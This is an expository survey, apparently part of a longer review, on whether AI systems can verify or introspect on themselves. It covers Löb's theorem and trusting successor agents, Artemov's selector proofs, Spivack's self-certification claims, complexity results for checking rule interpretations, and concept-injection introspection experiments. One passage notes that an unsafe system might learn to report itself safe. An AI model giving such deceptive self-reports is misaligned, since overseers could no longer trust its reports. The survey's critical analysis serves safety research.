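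Removing the counterpart of fact (c) does not by itself prevent a contradiction. Suppose a logic still has the rules that everything known is true and that the agent knows everything the logic proves. Let D be the sentence "the agent doesn't know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know D, which makes D true. But the logic has now proved D, so the agent does know it, which is a contradiction.

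Fact (c) is a theorem about proofs in PA, so a designer can't remove it by stipulation. A designer can redefine "provable", but this may accomplish nothing. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives the example of calling a sentence "provable" if it has a proof and isn't 0 = 1. Proving that 0 = 1 isn't "provable" is then trivial, but this leaves open whether S has an ordinary proof of 0 = 1.

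Weaver instead keeps ordinary provability and adds the notion of an *assertible* sentence, one that has a perfect justification. His axioms allow a step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse. He also drops the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. The extended system then proves that all its own theorems, and the sentence expressing its consistency, are assertible.

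M also needs a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits the same action. If M′ reports a proof of A in the extended system, M can then conclude that A is assertible and take the action. The rule also covers "A or Prov(A)", since A is assertible either way.

M still hasn't proved A, and the extra rule again relies on the designers' judgement that S is reliable. Weaver proves that if the axioms of S are true, the extended system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. The consistency of S alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent if PA is, but its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. If S is consistent, the axioms for assertibility are also compatible with every sentence being assertible, so M can't rule that out from within the system.

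Weaver also uses assertibility to construct an endless series of successors. He adds symbols κ1, κ2, κ3, ... with the axioms κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1, and so on. Ordinary whole numbers can't satisfy all these axioms at once, because they can't decrease forever. But they can satisfy any finite number of the axioms, and a proof uses only finitely many, so the axioms add no contradiction. The first agent may act if it proves that the action makes G "assertibly assertible ...", with κ1 repetitions. The next agent needs only κ2 repetitions, which is one fewer, so each agent can justify activating the next. However, no agent in the series has to prove that G itself will happen.

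### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent could also give up certainty and act on probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. M might estimate that the conclusion of a proof from M′ is 99.9% likely to be true, and decide that this is good enough.

An agent that reasons about its own probabilities faces a different paradox, which arises with the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2". If the agent assigns it 0.4 and is certain of having done so, it should be certain that the sentence is true, so 0.4 was wrong. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a reflection principle that avoids this paradox. If the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the agent must be certain that it does, but it need not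 be certain of the exact value. The agent can then assign the paradoxical sentence exactly 1/2 and remain unsure whether its probability is slightly below that. Demski and colleagues note that computing the full system is infeasible.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction* in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them. It treats probabilities as prices in a market and requires that no simple, efficient betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. An agent that uses it has reasonable beliefs about its own beliefs in the long run, but its early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem if it has to make an important decision early.

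Demski and colleagues use probabilities to study when an agent would leave itself unchanged. Their agent follows updateless decision theory, so it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. They prove that, under five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It needs to know the procedure that will make its later choices, but it doesn't need to predict those choices.

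The results depend heavily on their assumptions. One limits each modification to a single future decision. Others exclude cases where the agent fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. On the second press, an agent that thinks it probably pressed red before will press red again, so it could gain by modifying itself to press green. Another assumption is that the agent can accurately estimate the value of its best choice before working out what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

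A probabilistic agent also loses the guarantee that proofs were meant to provide. If each handover to a successor has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance that 1,000 handovers all go well is about 37%.

### Artemov's claim that arithmetic proves its own consistency

Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but argues that it has been misread and that PA can prove its own consistency. He objects to treating the sentence Con(PA) as the only correct way to express consistency.

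He replaces that sentence with an infinite list:

- "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1"
- "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1"
- "2 does not code a proof of 0 = 1"

and so on. If PA is consistent, it can prove each item by a finite calculation, but separate proofs don't amount to a proof of the whole list. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, therefore defines a *selector proof*. This consists of a program that produces a PA proof of item n for any given n, and a single PA proof that the program always succeeds. Mathematicians often argue this way. To prove the law of double negation for all formulas, for instance, they give a recipe that turns any formula into a proof of the law for that formula.

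Artemov's selector for consistency takes a number d and works as follows:

1. If d codes a PA proof, find a limit on the complexity of the formulas in it.
2. Construct a definition of truth that covers formulas up to that complexity. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic can't define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can do so up to any fixed limit.
3. Prove that the axioms used in d are true by this definition, and that each rule of inference leads from truths to truths. Every line of the proof is then true.
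4. Since 0 = 1 is not true, conclude that d does not code a proof of it.

Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that this procedure always produces a valid proof. Grobner extends the result to other theories, including ZF, a standard set theory. His version extracts the finite set of axioms that a given proof uses and relies on the theory being able to prove any such set consistent.

*Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov, 2025) argues that the list expresses consistency better than Con(PA) does. PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain extra elements larger than every ordinary whole number. "For every x" covers these elements too, and in some of these structures an extra element satisfies the formula for "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". That element doesn't correspond to an actual proof, because actual proofs are finite. Artemov concludes that Con(PA)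 is a stronger claim than consistency.

### What the critics dispute

Under the usual interpretation of arithmetic, "for every x" refers only to ordinary whole numbers, so Con(PA) means exactly that PA has no proof of a contradiction. The extra elements in nonstandard models are just as relevant to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares, yet people don't usually conclude that its formula is too strong. PA proves that theorem as a single sentence.

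Some logicians also doubt that the result is new or informative. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought such constructions had long been known. He compared Artemov's claim to an earlier one by Michael Detlefsen that he had found unconvincing.

Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out that even inconsistent theories can pass a similar test. A much simpler selector takes a number and checks whether it codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the selector writes out the calculation as a proof of that fact. If it does, the theory is inconsistent and can prove anything, so the selector uses the contradiction to prove that the number doesn't code such a proof. This selector always succeeds, even for PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that Heck had analysed a notion that Artemov himself had rejected.

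His 2026 survey excludes the simple selector by requiring a meaningful argument for consistency as well as its formal version in PA. He points out, fairly, that defenders of the usual view also have to use judgement to exclude contrived definitions of consistency. His selector does give a reason why each proof can't end in 0 = 1. But that reason convinces only someone who already accepts that PA's axioms are true, and such a person has an equally good reason to accept Con(PA).

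In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) sets aside the philosophical dispute and determines what selector proofs can establish. For any property of numbers that a program can check, PA has a selector proof that every number has the property exactly when PA proves that this follows from Con(PA). For the property "x doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1", the condition is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which is trivially true. The same result implies that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus Con(PA), unless that larger system is inconsistent.

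### Whether a selector helps M

Artemov concludes that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. Weaver's 2013 paper instead illustrates the barrier with the formal core of the simple selector, which he found in a 1962 paper by Solomon Feferman. S can prove "for every n, S proves that n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1". If S could always infer "for every n, A(n)" from "for every n, S proves A(n)", it would prove Con(S), which is impossible by Gödel's theorem if S is consistent.

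Suppose some number k did code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Given k, the selector would still produce a valid PA proof that k codes no such thing. PA, being inconsistent, would contain both proofs. The selector's output for k therefore shows that k doesn't code a contradiction only if one already trusts what PA proves.

M is in the same position with M′. For each number p, M can prove the sentence "if p codes a proof of A, then A", and it can also prove that all these sentences are provable. Once M′ gives it a particular p, M can use the sentence for that p, but it could already have checked p directly. Before then, M needs a single sentence that covers every p but has only the separate ones. Artemov proves that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so Löb's theorem still applies. Grobner, who is sympathetic to the approach, agrees that it provides no general step from "provable" to "true".

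The designers could give M that step as an extra rule, so that M may conclude "for every n, A(n)" whenever S proves that every instance is provable in S. M could then prove Con(S). But M would be reasoning in a system stronger than S, and it would need a further rule to trust an assistant that also used that system.

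## Networks that examine their own internals

A system can study its own weights without reasoning about its own proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to most forms of self-examination. Some people still argue that self-examination is impossible, either because a network is too small to contain itself or because a system could always contradict a prediction of its own behaviour. Experiments have tested whether language models can report anything accurate about their own activations.

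### Whether a network is too small to contain itself

A network with N bits of weights can't in general store a full copy of itself in fewer than N bits. The weights have 2^N possible settings, but there are fewer than 2^N strings shorter than N bits, so some settings would share a description. A network that used all its capacity to store the copy would have none left for examining it, and a larger network would have a larger copy to store.

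But a system can obtain a full copy of itself without storing one. Consider this instruction:

Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes out the entire instruction, including the part it quotes. The instruction contains only about half of its text in quoted form and uses that half twice. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programmers can rewrite any program in a general-purpose language so that it first generates its full text and then computes with it. The generated copy is held in working memory, outside the program.

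Trained weights seldom have this kind of structure, but an AI system that can run software has the simpler option of reading its weights from a file, a piece at a time. To compute interval bounds, for example, it needs only one layer's weights at once. Another system could read the same file just as well, so this kind of self-examination has no special advantage.

The amount of computation can still be a problem. Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token. If the model traced the computation for one token in writing, using one token per operation, it would have to write 16 billion tokens, which would take about 2.6 × 10^20 operations. Running a copy of itself on a computer would take only 16 billion operations. Verifying claims about all inputs is the same NP-complete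 problem for the model as for any other verifier.

Reading a network's weights is easier than understanding them. Interpretability researchers have complete access to the weights of many networks, yet even very small trained networks remain hard to explain completely. A network that reads its own weights starts with the same uninterpreted numbers that researchers have.

### Predictions that a system can contradict

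Suppose someone claims that a program P correctly predicts any system's answer to a yes-or-no question. We can build a system D that runs P to predict D's own answer and then gives the opposite answer, so P is wrong about D. This is a *diagonal argument*, the kind of reasoning Turing used for the halting problem.

The argument assumes that D has a description of itself to give to P, which it can get from a file or by Kleene's method. It also assumes that P always produces a prediction, that D receives it before answering, and that D can give either answer. If D has to answer within a million steps and P takes two million, D runs out of time before it receives the prediction, so P can simulate D's whole run and report the result correctly.

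A feedforward network performs a fixed number of steps and can't call another program, but someone could give it a prediction p of its own answer as an input, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the network computes y = 1 − p, every prediction is wrong. A verifier outside the network can still easily prove that y = 1 − p, which gives the network's answer to each prediction. The diagonal argument rules out a correct prediction that the network receives in advance, but it doesn't rule out the outside proof.

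Even a prediction given in advance can be correct if the answer is a number rather than a yes or no. When the prediction p can be any number from 0 to 1, predicting 1/2 gives the output 1/2. Any network whose output stays from 0 to 1 and varies continuously with p has at least one value of p that equals its output.

### Spivack's self-certification theorem

In Reflexive Reality's *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack uses a diagonal argument to reach a much broader conclusion. His theorem is that no "diagonal-capable" system, meaning one that can run programs and encode questions about itself, has a total internal self-certifier for any nontrivial extensional property. Such a certifier would always return a correct yes or no. A property is extensional if it depends only on what a system does, and nontrivial if some systems have it and others lack it.

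The formal version, summarised in Reflexive Reality's *Research Abstracts*, has two premises, called anti-decider closure and the fixed-point premise. Such proofs usually begin by assuming a certifier C that correctly judges whether any program is safe. A rule F then replaces every program C approves with a particular unsafe program, and every program C rejects with a particular safe one. Anti-decider closure makes F available, and the fixed-point premise guarantees a program p that behaves exactly like F(p). So p behaves like the unsafe program if C approves it and like the safe one if C rejects it, which means C is wrong about p.

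This is essentially Rice's theorem, and it has the same limits. The program p is constructed only to make C fail and need not be the AI system that runs C, so the theorem allows a system to reach a correct and well-justified verdict about itself. An external program that had to judge every program would fail in the same way, so it makes no difference whether C is inside the system. Spivack recommends a variety of external evaluators, but he accepts in his abstracts that the barrier returns if the evaluators together count as one diagonal-capable system.

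Spivack considers all capable AI systems diagonal-capable. But a network that performs a bounded computation can't run arbitrary programs to completion, so it doesn't meet the usual conditions for the fixed-point premise. According to the abstracts, total internal verifiers can exist without that premise. The proof assistant Lean has checked that the theorem follows from its premises, but not that any particular AI system satisfies them.

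Spivack also infers that a system's report of its own alignment is not evidence of alignment. This doesn't follow, since evidence need not be conclusive. If 99% of safe systems reported that they were safe and only 50% of unsafe ones did, such a report would roughly double the odds that a system was safe. These reports are hard to interpret because nobody knows the actual percentages, and an unsafe system might have learned to give the same report as a safe one.

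### Whether a set of rules has a consistent reading

Developers often train language models to follow written principles, which the models must interpret. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks whether a system can check its own interpretation. In Young's formal model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints forbid some combinations of meanings. Semantic self-verification is the problem of deciding whether at least one combination satisfies all the constraints.

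Young illustrates this with three principles:

- *Be helpful* means either doing what users ask or serving their best interests.
- *Be honest* means either avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- *Protect privacy* means either keeping data from outsiders or not recording conversations at all.

If helpfulness means doing what users ask, privacy can't mean never recording the conversation, because the system needs a record of it. If honesty means correcting misconceptions, helpfulness has to mean serving users' best interests, because a correction may go against what the user asked for. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, so the claim is true.

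Young translates 3-SAT into the general problem to prove that it is NP-complete. Each variable becomes a term, its two truth values become the term's two meanings, and each clause becomes a constraint. A consistent reading exists exactly when the formula has a solution, and anyone can quickly check a proposed reading.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on self-reference. The statement describes its own terms, yet no constraint depends on whether the statement is true. If we delete it and ask directly whether a consistent reading exists, we have the same problem. The difficulty comes from 3-SAT, and an outside examiner would face it too. A system that has already settled on one reading has a much easier task, because it only has to check that reading against each constraint. Passing this check doesn't show that the reading is the intended one, since five readings pass in the example.

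Young therefore asks the harder question of whether all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. In the example, they disagree on all three. Young conjectures that this question is complete for DP, a class of problems that combine an NP condition with a coNP one. A short construction confirms the conjecture. It takes two formulas with no variables in common, adds a term t, and requires the first formula to hold and the second to hold unless t has its first meaning. A consistent reading then exists, and all consistent readings agree on t, exactly when the first formula has a solution and the second has none. Deciding whether two formulas meet this condition is the standard DP-complete problem.

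NP-completeness doesn't support Young's further inference that a system that answers quickly can't have made a complete check of a particular set of rules. Twenty terms have about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can test in well under a second. Each constraint in the three-principle example involves only two terms, and known algorithms solve every problem of that form in time proportional to its length. Developers can also check a fixed set of rules once, before deployment, and store the result.

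Young replies that safety depends on the worst case because attackers will look for it, which is a good reason not to rely on average running times. But a system can refuse a request whenever its checker runs out of time, so a hard case need not produce an unsafe answer. Young also sensibly suggests writing rules as chains of simple "if this, then that" statements, which programs can check quickly. Developers can avoid much of the hardness this way.

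### Inserting a concept and asking about it

None of these theorems determines whether a language model's statements about itself reflect its activations. Conversation alone can't settle this, because models learn from text full of people describing their thoughts and can imitate those descriptions. Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by changing a model's activations and then asking the model what it detected. Anthropic first released the study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in October 2025.

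Lindsey obtained a vector for "bread" by recording a Claude model's activations after a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average activations for other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey then added the vector, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model could infer the concept from its own words.

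At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 different words. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The same vectors didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. In one failed trial, the researcher injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

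The model's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model answered "yes" 42% of the time with injection and 20% without, but only two of 50 responses suggested that it was aware of the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the conversation as if the model had written it. When asked about the word afterwards, the model tended to call it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's activations before that word, the model tended to describe it as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text. Lindsey describes this introspective ability as highly unreliable and warns that models may invent other details in their reports.

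### Detecting a change without identifying it

In 2026 other researchers repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, studied the smaller Gemma 3 and also tested it with the internal direction associated with refusing requests removed. Each of Lederman and Mahowald's figures in the table is from the best layer, and their rates exclude incoherent answers.

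| Model | Reported an injection | Reported one when there was none | Also named the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 0 of 30 | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 0 of 50 | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

The models reported an injection far more often than they identified it. Qwen said "apple" in 75% of the cases where it named a wrong concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the model began its answer, detection rates hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at later layers. They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is. The models may name the right concept mostly because the injected vector pushes them to talk about it.

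Their control questions also show that part of the raw rate comes from a tendency to agree with odd suggestions. At many layers, the injected model was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. In 29% of trials at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands. It reported its own injection more often, so some effect remains. The tendency to agree is worse in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection also pushed small open models towards "yes" on questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injection shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 39.1 percentage points on questions about introspection, and by up to 25.8 points on unrelated questions that the model often got wrong.

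The study of Gemma found features, in the layers soon after the point of injection, that respond to injected vectors and suppress later features that otherwise promote the answer "no". A single direction that means "yes" can't fully explain detection, because for 23% of the tested pairs from easily detected concepts, a vector and its exact opposite both triggered it. Before the model was trained to behave as an assistant, it couldn't detect injections, and reported one about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one.

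Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that injection changes something that isn't visible in the prompt, but doubt that the models are monitoring their activations. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. Sensitivity to anything irregular would explain these results, but they don't rule out self-monitoring, since a system could detect an unusual state without detecting its source.

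Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. One set of labels recorded how strongly a model favoured a fact it had learned over a false claim in the prompt. Llama 3 70B predicted these labels with 46% accuracy, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three possible labels. A simple classifier reached 50% using only the initial representations of two names in the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", without any later activations. The original result is therefore not evidence that the model consulted its internal state.

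### Whether models explain themselves better than others do

A model has *privileged access* if it can explain itself more accurately than another model with the same resources and the same information about the first model's inputs and outputs. This is a stricter standard than accuracy alone, because one model can learn a lot about another from its behavior.

Some results suggest that models have privileged access to their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict the results of three kinds of interpretability experiment on a target model. Models that started as copies of the target explained it best, even when the alternative was more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested the explanations that models ordinarily give for their answers. It replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different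 family that had given the same answer, then had a third model use the explanation to predict the first model's behaviour. The original explanations helped more, even when the replacements came from stronger models.

In other studies, models had no advantage in judging themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on claims about how each of them behaves. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Barez and colleagues mention a similar finding, that models guess their own temperature setting no better than they guess other models'.

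The difference may come from what the models had to explain. All models have equal access to examples of behaviour, but a copy of the target has an advantage in explaining the target's internal activations. It already uses the same directions for the same purposes, while a different model must first learn to translate them. Li's *Introspective Interpretability* gives this as a reason to expect privileged access. This would make a copy a more efficient examiner, but the advantage could come from compatible representations without the model monitoring itself.

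Each step of training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so explanations that were correct at the start may become wrong. Li suggests generating new ones during training, which takes a lot of computation. The 2025 study avoided the problem by having the trained copy explain the original, so strictly speaking the model wasn't explaining itself.

### Language models that label features

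Large networks can have far more features than people could label by hand, so researchers often use a language model to label them. They then score each label by how well the same model or another one can use it to predict which new passages activate the feature.

A high score doesn't guarantee a correct label. Suppose a feature responds only to years, such as 1987, but is labeled "numbers". The test contains 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, five of which contain other numbers. The label predicts activation correctly for 95% of the passages. If the researchers add 50 inactive passages with prices and telephone numbers, accuracy falls to 63%. The score therefore depends as much on the choice of inactive passages as on the label. As described earlier, labels can also score well on networks with random weights.

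Errors that an examiner shares with the model it examines are harder to catch. Suppose a model can't distinguish an edible mushroom from a poisonous one that looks similar, and one of its features is active for both. A copy of the model labels the feature "edible mushrooms". During scoring, the copy reads a description of the poisonous species, mistakes it for the edible one, and correctly predicts that the feature will be active. The label gets a perfect score even though the feature is also active for a poisonous mushroom.

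As with proof checkers, a second examiner helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Language models learn from much of the same text, so many of their mistakes probably overlap. Spivack's work includes an almost obvious theorem that applies well here: verifiers that all cover the same cases can't cover more by working together.

Researchers can check a feature's label by intervening on the feature, without using a language model to evaluate it. If the label "numbers" is right, strengthening the feature should make the model write more prices and quantities as well as years. If only years become more common, the label is too broad. Researchers can also test the examiner by injecting a vector whose meaning they already know, as Lindsey did, and checking whether the examiner labels it correctly.

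The mushroom label would pass many such tests. Strengthening the feature might well make the model describe more mushrooms as safe to eat, as one would expect from the label, because the model uses the feature as if it meant "edible". To find the error, someone has to test the label on mushrooms that a botanist has already identified.
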